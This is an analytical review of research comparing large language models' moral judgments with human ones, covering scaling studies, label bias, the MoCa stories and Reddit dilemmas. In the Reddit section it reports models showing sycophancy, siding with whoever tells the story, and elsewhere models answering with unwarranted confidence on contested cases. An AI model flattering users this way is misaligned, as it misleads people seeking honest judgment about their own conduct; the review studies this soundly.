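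In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 language model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. The configurations include different sizes and versions from the same family, and some models appear twice, once with reasoning mode on and once with it off. Standard models each answered 10,000 generated dilemmas, and reasoning models answered the first 5,000 because they took longer.

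Distance from human judgments was proportional to model size to the power −0.10 (standard error 0.01), so a model ten times larger is typically about 21% closer to people. Halving the distance takes about a thousandfold increase in size. The table shows what Takemoto's coefficients imply at four sizes. The middle column comes from the statistical model that includes only size, and the last column from the one that also includes release date and reasoning.

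| Parameters | Typical distance from people | Change in distance with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.39 | −30% |
| 10 billion | 1.11 | −20% |
| 100 billion | 0.89 | −9% |
| 1,000 billion | 0.71 | +4% |

At 10 billion parameters, the typical model is about as far from human judgments as random choice is, and smaller models typically do worse than chance on this measure. This may explain the threshold in the 52-model study, although the fitted curve is smooth and has no jump at 10 billion.

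Model size accounts for half of the variation in the logarithm of distance (R² = 0.50). After allowing for differences between model families, a typical configuration is still 20% to 25% above or below the fitted line, which is about the effect of a tenfold difference in size. Takemoto also reports, from inspecting the plot, that large models cluster more tightly around the line.

The evidence for a power law in particular is weak. A logarithmic curve has an R² of 0.47, which is not strictly comparable with the power law's R² because the latter describes variation in the logarithm of distance rather than in distance itself. The data support little more than the conclusion that larger models tend to be closer to human judgments, though Takemoto suggests that the pattern may be a fundamental scaling law for moral judgment.

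### Post-training, data and release dates

These studies can't show whether size brings a model's judgments closer to people's before post-training. Takemoto used instruction-tuned or chat versions wherever possible. That was sensible because base models follow instructions poorly, but it means that nearly every point on the curve reflects both the scale of pretraining and a company's post-training. Larger base models may already have more human-like preferences, or they may respond better to the same tuning, or get better tuning because they are flagship products.

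Takemoto divided the configurations into DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and all others, and distance from human judgments fell with size in every group. A single company with large models and unusually good data therefore can't explain the whole trend. But each group has only 8 to 19 configurations, and models of different sizes within a family can still differ in tuning or the amount of training data. Takemoto acknowledges that isolating the effect of size would take controlled experiments, which are impractical for models this large.

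The sizes of GPT and Claude models are uncertain because their developers don't disclose them. Takemoto took estimates from a paper about detecting medical errors in clinical notes. If an estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the model's expected distance is wrong by about a fifth.

Release date made no detectable difference once Takemoto had accounted for size (p = 0.76). The estimate is compatible with anything from about 8% less distance per year to about 14% more, so a large yearly improvement at a given size looks unlikely. Takemoto interprets this as a sign that better training practices and alignment techniques did not help as much as size or reasoning, at least in this period. That interpretation seems too strong, because about 95% of the models came out in 2024 and 2025, when post-training was already standard, and release date is a poor guide to which methods a developer used. Post-training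 could have had a large effect on every model in the sample without producing a difference by release date.

### Answers that depend on the label

A more serious problem is that Takemoto's original program for generating the dilemmas placed the options unevenly, as Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. In dilemmas between passengers and pedestrians, passengers always had one label and pedestrians the other. The labels for staying and swerving were also fixed. For each of the six contrasts between characters, one side was under "Case 1" about three quarters of the time.

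With this arrangement, a model that always answered "Case 1" regardless of the story would seem to have strong moral preferences. Its AMCEs for passengers and for inaction would each be 1 or −1, while the human values are close to zero. Those two errors alone would put it roughly 1.4 from the human values, farther than a model that answered at random.

Small models do behave like this. Oh and Demberg generated new dilemmas with balanced labels and tested several models on them. The instruction-tuned version of OLMo, a small open model, chose "Case 2" 99% of the time. The version also trained with DPO chose it 96% of the time, so preference training barely changed this tendency. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters chose it only 53% of the time. On the balanced dilemmas, OLMo's AMCEs were close to zero for many factors, and the larger models' preferences often differed substantially from those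 in Takemoto's first study.

Part of the decline in distance could therefore come from larger models being less prone to favor a particular option label. Takemoto's 2026 paper says it follows the earlier method and mentions no correction for the placement of options. It cites Oh and Demberg only to note that other prompts might give different numbers, and says the direction of the trend should hold. That is probably right, since a model has to understand a dilemma before it can agree with anyone about it. But the typical distance of 1.39 at a billion parameters is suspiciously close to what a model would produce by always choosing the same label, so the results for the smallest models may reflect reading comprehension more than moral judgment.

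Larger models answer more consistently when the prompt changes, but their answers still often vary. Oh and Demberg tried 16 versions of the prompt, with changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters gave the same answer in all 16 versions for 12.6% of the dilemmas, compared with 1.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and zero for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. An AMCE from one prompt is therefore weak evidence of a model's preferences.

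### Reasoning modes

Configurations that wrote out reasoning before answering agreed more closely with people, and this advantage was significantly larger in small models (p = 0.024 for the interaction between size and reasoning). Based on Takemoto's coefficients, the benefit disappears at around 550 billion parameters, so the +4% in the table is best read as no clear effect.

Takemoto suggests that very large models already capture much of what reasoning adds. The label problem is another possible explanation. The original prompt requires a one-word answer, so a standard model can't compare the cases in writing first. A small model that first writes about who would die in each case is more likely to base its answer on the story rather than the label. If this explanation is right, reasoning helps small models mostly by tying their answers to the content of the question, and the benefit should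 shrink on a balanced set of dilemmas. The reasoning group also includes both models run with thinking switched on and models trained specially for reasoning, so the benefit may not come only from writing more before answering.

Other tests of reasoning modes find little change, although they measure different things. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five frontier models with thinking on and off. The models' agreement with each other on moral verdicts was 0.78 in one mode and 0.79 in the other, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On 21 scenarios that divided the models, thinking raised agreement from 0.08 to 0.23, but this result was only suggestive after a correction for multiple tests. These results don't contradict Takemoto's finding, because models can agree with each other and still disagree with people. They are also consistent with reasoning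 having a small effect in the largest models.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested whether reasoning makes verdicts more stable across three question formats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three formats for 69.2% of cases with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. For DeepSeek, the figures were 61.3% for the reasoning model and 58.6% for the standard model. Reasoning may help a small model understand a self-driving-car dilemma, but it hasn't made larger models' moral verdicts much less dependent on the question format.

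### The right direction with too much certainty

A model can favor the same side as most people on every factor and still be far from them, because distance also depends on how strongly it favors that side. bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that many models put excessive weight on particular principles. On one factor, GPT-4 had an AMCE above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for humans. In a choice between two sides, an AMCE of 0.6 means that people spare the favored side 80% of the time, and 0.9 means that the model spares it 95% of the time. GPT-4 therefore has majority agreement with people on this factor, but its distributional agreement is weaker because it spares the other side much less often than they do.

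Errors of this kind could account for much of the remaining distance in large models. A hypothetical model might always spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer and the young over the old, and match people exactly on the other six factors. It would favor the same side as people on every factor, yet its distance would be about 0.8, which is typical of a model with around 300 billion parameters on Takemoto's curve. The distance alone can't distinguish this model from one with some preferences that people reject.

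The pattern looks like the sharpening that the theory of preference training predicts. Under the earlier formula, training would move a model from 80% to 95% if it multiplied the model's odds by about five, from 4 to 19. But neither of the large studies compares GPT-4 with its base model, so the cause could equally be pretraining, instruction tuning, the sampling settings or a capable model's consistency in applying a rule.

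Human inattention may also widen the gap. In Awad and colleagues' data, the factors had larger effects when visitors opened the written description of a dilemma, which suggests that some visitors who didn't open it misread the pictures. People's true preferences may therefore be a little stronger than the published AMCEs, which would make GPT-4 a little less extreme by comparison.

### What the human average leaves out

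These studies compare models with only nine averages from the Moral Machine, although Takemoto describes its results as preference distributions that capture value pluralism. An AMCE of 0.49 for age could come from people who are each torn or from a population divided into firm camps, just as a 60/40 vote behind a reward could. A model could match it by sparing the young in 74.5% of dilemmas and the old in the rest, with complete certainty each time. Its distance on age would be zero, even though it would show no disagreement about any individual dilemma.

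The average also combines countries with different preferences, which Awad and colleagues found fall into three broad clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in a "Southern" cluster of mostly Latin American countries. A model that moves toward the global average could be moving away from one of these clusters. Takemoto notes that the relationship between model size and agreement might look different if models were compared with regional preferences.

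The average also doesn't come from a random sample of the world's population. About 70% of participants were male, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Still, the directions of the preferences seem fairly robust. Splitting the 492,921 visitors who filled in a survey by age, gender, income, education, politics or religion didn't reverse any of the nine preferences. Reweighting the American respondents to match the US population also changed little, except for the preference for sparing pedestrians. But reweighting assumes that, say, the older women who played the game resemble those who didn't, which is doubtful for a viral website about self-driving cars.

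Even the strong preferences may partly result from the format. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that people seem to want cars to value some human lives above others because the Moral Machine forces them to choose between two groups. Their own studies, which used a revised format, challenged the conclusion that people want this. If they are right, the AMCE for age partly reflects the lack of an option to treat everyone equally. Models also have to choose between two groups. In Oh and Demberg's replication, about a fifth of Llama 2's responses were invalid, typically because it replied that it couldn't choose between the cases. The analysis discards such responses, though some people would consider declining to choose the best answer.

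All of this evidence concerns one unusual kind of dilemma, and the trend may not extend to others. MoCa's moral stories, for which Nie and colleagues also computed AMCEs, offer a different test. A result on moral foundations (the scheme that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty) suggests the opposite trend.

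## Successive models on vignettes from moral psychology

Whereas the Moral Machine varies who dies, psychologists have more often varied how the victim dies, which can reverse people's verdicts. In the "switch" version of the trolley problem, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five. In the "footbridge" version, the bystander stops the trolley by pushing one person in front of it. Both versions sacrifice one person to save five, but in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 65% of participants judged the sacrifice appropriate in the switch case and only 27% in the footbridge case.

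The two cases differ in more than one way. The footbridge victim's death is the means of saving the others, and the bystander also has to use physical force. MoCa, which Nie and colleagues built from published experiments, codes five factors in its moral stories:

- *Causal role*: the harm is either a means to the good outcome or a side effect.
- *Personal force*: the agent harms the victim directly or through something like a switch.
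- *Evitability*: the harm would have happened anyway, or it wouldn't have.
- *Beneficence*: the agent benefits too, or only other people do.
- *Locus of intervention*: the agent acts on the source of the danger, for example by shooting down a hijacked plane, or on the people in danger, for example by redirecting the plane into a building with fewer people in it.

In one story, the agent kills a teenager who is about to set off a bomb. The killing is a means of saving others and requires personal force, but the death is inevitable because the bomb would have killed the teenager anyway. Factors beyond these five also affect people's verdicts. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) lists what the agent intended, what the agent knew and how severe the outcome was.

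### Five OpenAI models on 62 stories

MoCa's British and American respondents accepted the act in 23 of the 62 stories, rejected it in 10 and were too divided on the other 29 to give a clear verdict. Agreement here means the stricter, three-way measure, which counts "ambiguous" as a verdict. The AUC (area under the curve) covers only the 33 stories with a clear verdict. It is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of "yes" to a story in which people accepted the act than to one in which they rejected it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

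| Model | Training | Agreement | AUC | Average error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie-v1 | instruction tuning | 26.6% ± 8.1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 1.32 |
| GPT-3.5 davinci-v2 | instruction tuning of a code model | 32.3% ± 8.1 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 davinci-v3 | davinci-v2 plus RLHF | 20.2% ± 7.3 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 2.61 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | RLHF, for chat | 40.3% ± 8.9 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1.49 |
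| GPT-4 | multimodal, for chat | 41.9% ± 8.9 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 1.28 |

The agreement scores appear to show progress with one setback, even though GPT-4 scores lower than a baseline that gives 50% for every story. That baseline would always fall in the ambiguous class, so it would match people's judgments on 29 of 62 stories, or 47%. Its cross-entropy would be 0.69, lower than that of any of the 12 models for which Nie and colleagues report one. A model that never gives an ambiguous answer can't score above 53% on MoCa, because it would miss all 29 of those stories.

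The 95% intervals are wide and probably should be wider. Ordinary sampling error on 41.9% of 62 stories is about 12 percentage points either way, but the reported margin is 8.9. The results for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 differ by one story.

### From davinci-v2 to davinci-v3

OpenAI made davinci-v3 by training davinci-v2 with PPO against reward models, so comparing the two is the closest MoCa comes to isolating the effect of preference training. The paper's results section says that RLHF seems to have lowered agreement on the moral stories and raised it from 37.8% to 41.3% on a separate set of 144 stories about what caused an event. The table supports this account over the one in the paper's list of contributions, which says that larger models and RLHF lead to better alignment with people.

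The 12-point fall in agreement might be chance, since its standard error is about 8 points if we treat the two scores as independent. But average error on the moral stories rose from 0.30 to 0.51, and cross-entropy more than tripled. On the causal stories, average error rose from 0.31 to 0.41 and cross-entropy from 0.72 to 1.39, even though agreement went up. So davinci-v3 chose the same class as people more often on causal questions while its probabilities moved further from theirs, as one would expect from a model that has become much more certain.

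Davinci-v3's ability to tell accepted acts from rejected ones may not have changed. The AUC on moral stories fell only from 0.67 to 0.61, and its standard error with 33 clear stories is about 0.1. The figures would fit a model that answers "no" with great confidence to most stories, because a model that always said "no" would agree with people 16% of the time, close to davinci-v3's 20%. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes a study that found a similar tendency in language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama, which favored inaction in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes".

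The prompt matters about as much as the training step. Nie and colleagues also put a persona before each story, such as "Jane Smith is a liberal activist". Davinci-v2's agreement ranged from 18.5% with the worst of 25 personas to 37.1% with the best. Averaged over all the personas, davinci-v2 scored 28.9% and davinci-v3 28.8%, both with a cross-entropy of 0.86. If those figures are right, the effect of RLHF on moral stories disappears when the model is given a persona. But the two models' persona results on moral stories are nearly identical on every measure, so a copying error is possible.

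An automated search for better prompts produced "James is a consequentialist", meaning someone who judges acts by their results. This prompt raised davinci-v2's agreement to 40.4%, almost GPT-4's level, but the AUC dropped to 0.46, so it didn't help the model distinguish acceptable acts from unacceptable ones. The higher agreement also doesn't show that people are consequentialists. In one wartime story, participants overwhelmingly refused to kill five children in an orphanage to save hundreds of others.

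### The size comparison and the chat models

Nie and colleagues also conclude that agreement improves with size. They compare curie-v1, which has 6.7 billion parameters, with a 175-billion-parameter "davinci-v1" trained in the same way. But the results include no davinci-v1, and the next sentence uses davinci-v2 instead. According to the appendix, both curie-v1 and davinci-v2 were instruction-tuned on human-written demonstrations, but davinci-v2 started from a code model, so the two differ in more than size. The 6-point gap in agreement is also smaller than its standard error. The rise in AUC from 0.45 to 0.67 is better evidence, though still weak with so few stories.

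MoCa can't show what instruction tuning itself does, because every GPT-3 model in it had already gone through that stage.

Agreement doubled from davinci-v3 to GPT-3.5-turbo, but the scoring method also changed, which led Nie and colleagues to warn against comparing chat and completion models. The chat models could answer "not sure", which counted as 50%, and any other answer counted as 100% certain. The team had first sampled ten answers to a few stories at a high temperature and were surprised to get the same answer every time. This was a very small check, but it suggests that these early chat models already nearly always gave the same answer when asked the same question again.

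### Means, side effects and personal force

Overall agreement can't show whether a model reaches its judgments for the same reasons as people. To examine this, Nie and colleagues computed each factor's average marginal component effect (AMCE), which here is how much the factor changes the probability of a "yes" answer.

These AMCEs are weaker evidence than the Moral Machine's, which come from randomly generated dilemmas. MoCa's stories come from four papers written for other purposes. If most of the stories with personal force also involve harm as a means, for example, the two effects are hard to separate. Nie and colleagues argue that mixing stories from different papers makes the factors roughly random, but accept that the estimates may be biased.

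People were less willing to permit harm that required personal force, and only GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 showed the same preference. People were also more willing to permit harm as a side effect than as a means, but no model clearly showed this preference. A model without it would judge a bombing raid that kills bystanders as a side effect much like one that kills them on purpose to end a war sooner, though many people think the difference matters a great deal.

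Some models, including davinci-v2, may have had no preference about means and side effects because they couldn't reliably tell them apart. When Nie and colleagues gave davinci-v2 a passage and asked whether the harm was a means or a side effect, it was right 57.9% of the time, less than the 62.5% it would have scored by always guessing the more common label. It did better on personal force, scoring 72.9% against a baseline of 50%.

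This explanation fits GPT-4 less well. The team asked models to explain verdicts that differed from people's, checked the explanations for ten moral stories per model, and found misstated facts in three of curie's and none of GPT-4's. To the team, Claude-v1, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 seemed to follow fixed principles regardless of circumstances, usually refusing to act even when acting would save more lives, though they tended to favor self-sacrifice. These impressions come from a few dozen explanations at most, and a model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer.

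The models also differed on self-interest. People were more willing to permit an act when the agent benefited too, and so were curie and an even smaller GPT-3 model. Davinci-v3, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 leaned the other way, towards acts that benefit only others. Claude-v1, which also went through RLHF, seemed to lean the same way as people, so RLHF alone doesn't determine the direction. Nie and colleagues point out that people often act in their own interest but want others to be altruistic. Annotators who compare a model's replies are judging somebody else's behavior, so preference training could make a model more altruistic than the annotators are.

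### When one detail of the dilemma changes

MoCa's models are now several generations old. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) used the same three-way measure of agreement on 22 post-trained models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also tested how changing one detail affects the models' verdicts.

Each dilemma pits a moral rule against a reason to break it. In one, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that took them. A "consequentialist" variant adds that killing the leader could prevent further crimes, an "emotional" one describes the hostages' terrified screams, and a "relational" one makes the hostages your family. Each model answered every version 60 times, in three question formats and with the two actions in both orders. For comparison, 132 volunteers answered 20 of the dilemmas and saw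 only one version of each. Most were under 35, and 86% were European.

People were divided on 12 of the 20 dilemmas, with between 30% and 70% choosing to break the rule. The Claude 4.5 and GPT models fell in that range on at most four.

| Model | Agreement | Average error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 30% | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 45% | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.33 | 1.84 |
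| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 0.24 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40% | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 0.27 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 0.41 | 3.44 |

GPT-4o mini agreed with people more than twice as often as Llama-2-7B-Chat, but its probabilities were slightly further from theirs on average and its cross-entropy was almost four times as high. The full results follow the same pattern. The 11 open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters agreed with people 37% of the time on average, compared with 48% for the other 11, which are larger or of undisclosed size. The average error was 0.32 in both groups, and mean cross-entropy was 1.59 for the small models and 2.08 for the rest. Larger models more often choose the answer people lean towards, but they are no better at estimating how strongly people lean and are more confident when wrong.

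A low cross-entropy is easy to achieve here, since a constant prediction of 50% would score 0.69 and beat all 22 models. Sauter and Schirmer attribute the hesitation of Llama-2-7B-Chat and some other small models mostly to noise, because it isn't accompanied by agreement with humans about which dilemmas are hard.

Newer releases don't agree with people more reliably than older ones. Between DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, agreement fell by 20 percentage points while cross-entropy improved. Between the two Claude Haiku models, agreement stayed the same and both error measures got worse. But with only 20 dilemmas, each one is worth 5 points, so most of these differences in agreement could be due to chance.

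Sauter and Schirmer suspect that preference training makes the closed models so decisive because it penalizes noncommittal replies. Their study has no base models to test this, but three of the open models were built on the same base model, Mistral-7B. Two of them had only instruction tuning, and both agreed with people on 35% of dilemmas, with cross-entropies of 0.82 and 0.89. The third, Zephyr, also went through DPO and agreed on 40%, one dilemma more, with a cross-entropy of 1.50. This fits their explanation, but three different teams tuned these models on different data, so DPO may not be the reason.

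The variants made both people and models more willing to break the rule. People's willingness rose by 12 percentage points when the beneficiary was someone close, 11 with the emotional details and 8 with the explicit consequences. For most models, by contrast, the explicit consequences had the largest effect. When a dilemma included an explicit order, such as a command to stand down while civilians were at risk, the variants barely changed the models' answers, though they changed people's a lot. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that training models to follow instructions may cause this.

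They also checked whether each model's verdicts changed most on the same dilemmas as people's. OpenHermes, one of the Mistral models, had a rank correlation of 0.61 with people for the emotional variants, the highest of any model. It agreed with people on only 35% of the original dilemmas, however. GPT-4.1 agreed on 50%, but its correlation for the consequentialist variants was slightly negative.

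Sauter and Schirmer conclude from cases like these that agreement and human-like sensitivity to context are largely detached, which slightly overstates the separation. Across the 22 models, the average of a model's three correlations has a correlation of about 0.6 with its agreement. Models that agree with people more therefore also tend to respond to context more as people do, with large exceptions. With 20 dilemmas, a single correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be distinguishable from zero, and only 6 of the 66 do.

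### A drift away from the average American

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that the moral judgments of larger and more capable models differ more from people's. Kirgis gave 21 models from six companies 116 one-sentence vignettes, each describing a violation of one moral foundation or of a social convention. In one care vignette, a teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway. In a loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The models rated how wrong each act was from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"), and Kirgis compared their averages with those of a nationally representative US sample from a 2015 study.

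The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as worse than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as milder. The gap was widest for loyalty, especially for OpenAI's models. In moral foundations research, liberals put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the foundations more equally, so Kirgis calls the overall pattern a liberal slant.

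The finding about size and capability is based on a two-dimensional plot of the models and the human average. Kirgis made it with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points differs most. Newer and more capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are far from the human average, while smaller and earlier models are closer, as are those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. Almost every company's models move away from the human average as they become larger and more capable, putting less weight on loyalty and authority and more on care, fairness and liberty.

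This is weak evidence for a trend. The study includes two to six models per company, many of undisclosed size, and Kirgis doesn't estimate how much distance grows with size. The two axes also show the largest differences among the models, which may not be the ones that best separate models from people. Each category has fewer than 17 vignettes on average. Kirgis acknowledges the small samples of questions and responses, and the reliance on a single group of human respondents.

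The study was not designed to identify causes either. Models from the same company cluster together, which would make sense if post-training caused the differences, but companies also choose their own pretraining data. Kirgis mentions one possible cause specific to loyalty. Loyalty often conflicts with honesty, and developers train models to be honest, so a model could be lenient towards the employee's joke because what he said was true.

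### How models can move closer and further away

Kirgis's result seems to conflict with other findings, but the studies asked models to do different things. On the Moral Machine, larger models were closer to human judgments, and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which larger models matched people's moral and political values more closely.

Better reading comprehension and less label bias would bring larger models' judgments on self-driving-car dilemmas closer to people's, whatever the models' values. Kirgis's vignettes are one sentence long and easy to understand. Once a model understands them, more capability can't bring its judgments much closer to people's, and differences in how it weighs loyalty or care become easier to see.

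The rating scale matters too. In Kirgis's study, a model can agree with nearly everyone that an act is wrong and still miss the average rating by a full point. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that, in research by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues, ratings by GPT-4o and text-davinci-003 (MoCa's davinci-v3) correlated highly with those of 940 people across 60 situations, but differed clearly in 52 of them. A high correlation is easy to reach when the situations range from plainly good to plainly bad, whereas MoCa's stories are mostly hard cases. That probably explains why text-davinci-003 correlated highly with people in Grizzard's study but agreed with them only 20% of the time in MoCa.

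Even the correlation with human ratings can depend on familiar wording. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-3.5's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's across 464 scenarios, then changes a few words in 30 of them. People gave an average rating of 2.56 to someone who always pays off debts before "buying things for themselves", and −0.32 when the last words became "buying food for their children". GPT-4o-mini's average barely changed, from 3.70 to 3.81. Its ratings of the second version had a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 2.34 for people, so they barely reflected people's disagreement about the case.

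This loss of variation could also produce part of the drift that Kirgis found, without changing which values a model favors. Suppose 60% of people rate a minor disloyalty 1 and 40% rate it 3, for an average of 1.8. A model that always gives the most common answer is 0.8 too lenient. If 60% rate a cruel act 4 and 40% rate it 2, the average is 3.2, and the same model is 0.8 too harsh. The model would seem to undervalue loyalty and overvalue care, even though it gave the majority's answer both times. Grizzard's team did find that the two ChatGPT models rated bad acts as worse than people did and neutral ones as better, and most of Kirgis's models rated breaches of mere convention at about 0.

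If the loyalty gap differs as much between companies as Kirgis's results suggest, exaggeration can fully explain it only if some companies' models exaggerate more than others. Comparing loyalty and care vignettes that people rate as equally wrong, and disagree about to the same extent, would help to separate exaggeration from a real difference in values.

The human samples also differ. The Moral Machine's visitors came from all over the world, while Kirgis's baseline is a cross-section of American adults. A model that rates loyalty below the American average could be close to the average of a younger or more liberal group.

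## Everyday dilemmas on which people disagree

The Moral Dilemma Dataset, which Russo and colleagues built from r/AmItheAsshole, has 1,618 dilemmas. That is enough to check whether models match people less well on contested cases, as the theory of preference training predicts. MoCa has 62 stories, and Sauter and Schirmer had human answers for only 20 dilemmas, too few in either case to sort by how much people disagree.

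In one dilemma, a 16-year-old cashier breaks a store rule she didn't know about, and her supervisor, who is also her sister, files a disciplinary write-up. In another, a woman tells her fiancé to get out of her car after he ignores her on a date night.

### From a forum thread to a gap

One post asks whether it is okay not to pay for a brother's graduate school when the poster can afford it but has two children. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 18 of 32 commenters found the refusal acceptable, a share of 0.5625. Russo and colleagues would then give the dilemma to a model 32 times, once for each human judgment, and ask each time for a verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" followed by a reason. If 30 of the 32 replies were "acceptable", the model's share would be 0.9375 and the gap between the two shares would be 0.375, even though the model's most common verdict matched that of the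 human majority.

It matters whether a model's answers as a whole match the spread of human judgment, because a single deployed model answers a great many people. If it always judges people who refuse to pay for a brother's degree to be not at fault, none of them will hear the objection that nearly half of the commenters would have raised. This matters even if one person asked the same question 32 times would also repeat the same verdict. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) make a similar comparison in *Who Gets the Kidney?* and answer this point by saying that they are not treating the model as a population.

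The human shares also have problems. The commenters chose to take part, and Russo and colleagues warn that data from an English-speaking forum probably reflect Anglo-American norms. Commenters can also read earlier verdicts before they post their own. If they tend to join the side that is ahead, 32 comments represent fewer than 32 independent opinions, and some of the apparent consensus is imitation. The dataset leaves out verdicts that both sides or neither side was at fault, though these made up under 2% of comments.

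The commenters read the original posts, while the models read the neutral retellings. The rewriting guarded against memorization and also reduced what the team considers sycophancy, a tendency to side with whoever is telling the story. On the original posts, models matched the commenters well when more than 90% of them supported the poster (a KL divergence of 0.12) but much less well when more than 90% blamed the poster (above 0.35). With the retellings, the two figures were 0.12 and 0.14. But people who ask a chatbot for advice tell the story themselves, so the dataset probably overstates how good models are at telling users they were wrong.

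### The gap by level of consensus

Russo and colleagues sorted the dilemmas into five bands by the share of commenters on the majority side, from 50–60% to 90–100%. Each band has 323 or 324 dilemmas. The table gives the average gap for the GPT models and for a "council" that pools verdicts from all ten models tested. The last two rows are calculations for imaginary models, assuming dilemmas are spread evenly within each band.

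| | All dilemmas | Majority of 50–60% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Council of ten models | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Always the majority's verdict | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Always an even split | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Averaged over all the dilemmas, a program that always answered 50% would do as well as the GPT models and better than the Claude models, which had an average error of 0.28. The models came close to human judgments where more than 90% of commenters agreed, while the 50% program would miss by about 0.45 on those dilemmas. So the models can identify acts that nearly everyone accepts or condemns. They do far worse than the 50% program where commenters were almost evenly split.

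Russo and colleagues conclude that models approximate majority opinion and overlook the diversity of human judgment. The results fit that conclusion, but any confident model's gap from human judgments grows with the size of the minority. The growth therefore shows only that models stay confident on contested dilemmas, not that these dilemmas are especially hard for them to judge. The models are not completely confident, because a gap of 0.34 corresponds to a model splitting 89/11 where people split 55/45.

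When people were almost evenly split, even the best models often settled on one verdict, which was usually "acceptable" according to an earlier version of Russo and colleagues' paper. On MoCa's stories, davinci-v3 seemed to lean towards "no". But the questions differ, and a model trained to be inoffensive might both say "no" to permitting a harm and clear the person at the center of a story by answering "acceptable".

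The average gap was wider at temperature 0, at 0.34 instead of 0.25 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.41 instead of 0.29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Telling models to answer as Reddit users of a given age and gender didn't help. The average gap was 0.29 with those personas and 0.27 when they also included political leaning, both wider than the GPT models' gaps without a persona. The council, which pooled ten models, did best, presumably because different models sometimes reach different verdicts, but most of the gap remained.

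### Fewer values in the reasons

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Russo and colleagues used a classifier to extract the values mentioned in each human and model rationale, and found 3,783 different expressions, such as "emotional well-being of your brother". They then grouped these into 60 values using automatic clustering and five human reviewers.

The ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6% of their value mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Nine values appeared on both lists, so the models mentioned mostly the same common values as people, but these made up a much larger share of their mentions. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's, and care for 12.7% and 3.9%.

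Those totals exaggerate the difference for a single dilemma. Normalized entropy, which would be 1 if a dilemma's rationales mentioned all the values equally often, averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. The difference was larger on contested dilemmas. Some difference is expected anyway, because dozens of people who write differently are being compared with one model that answers the same prompt dozens of times.

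### Dynamic Moral Profiling

Russo and colleagues' remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, gives the model a different set of values each time it answers. It works as follows:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in the human rationales. This gives an overall distribution, *G*₀.
2. For each topic, draw a distribution *G*ₜ from Dirichlet(α*G*₀). A Dirichlet distribution generates sets of proportions that add up to one, and a higher α keeps them closer to *G*₀.
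3. For a dilemma with 32 human judgments, draw 32 value profiles from its topic's distribution. A profile might be autonomy 0.5, family 0.3 and responsibility 0.2.
4. Ask for one verdict per profile, with an instruction to judge entirely by the values in it.

The profiles don't contain the human verdicts, and a model could in principle keep its original verdict and justify it with the new values. In practice the verdicts changed. The average gap between the human and model shares of "acceptable" fell from 22 percentage points for the council to 8. Russo and colleagues report this relative reduction as a 64.3% improvement, but it does not mean that models got 64.3% more dilemmas right or that their values became that much closer to people's. The top ten values still made up 51.3% of mentions.

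The 64.3% is probably somewhat too high as an estimate for new dilemmas. The team took the value frequencies from comments on the test dilemmas themselves, and the result depends heavily on α. The gap was 8.0 points with α at 10, but 13.7 at 5 and 11.6 at 20. On 300 dilemmas that the team hadn't used to build the list of values, the gap fell from 24 points to 11, a reduction of 54.2%, which is still large.

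On the most contested dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. Coin tosses would do about as well there, so randomness alone could explain this part of the gain. It can't explain the overall result, because coin tosses would miss badly wherever people agree. The 5-point gap is also surprisingly small. With 32 independent answers to each of these dilemmas, even a model whose probabilities exactly matched the human shares would miss by about 7 points, so the team may have pooled more answers than that.

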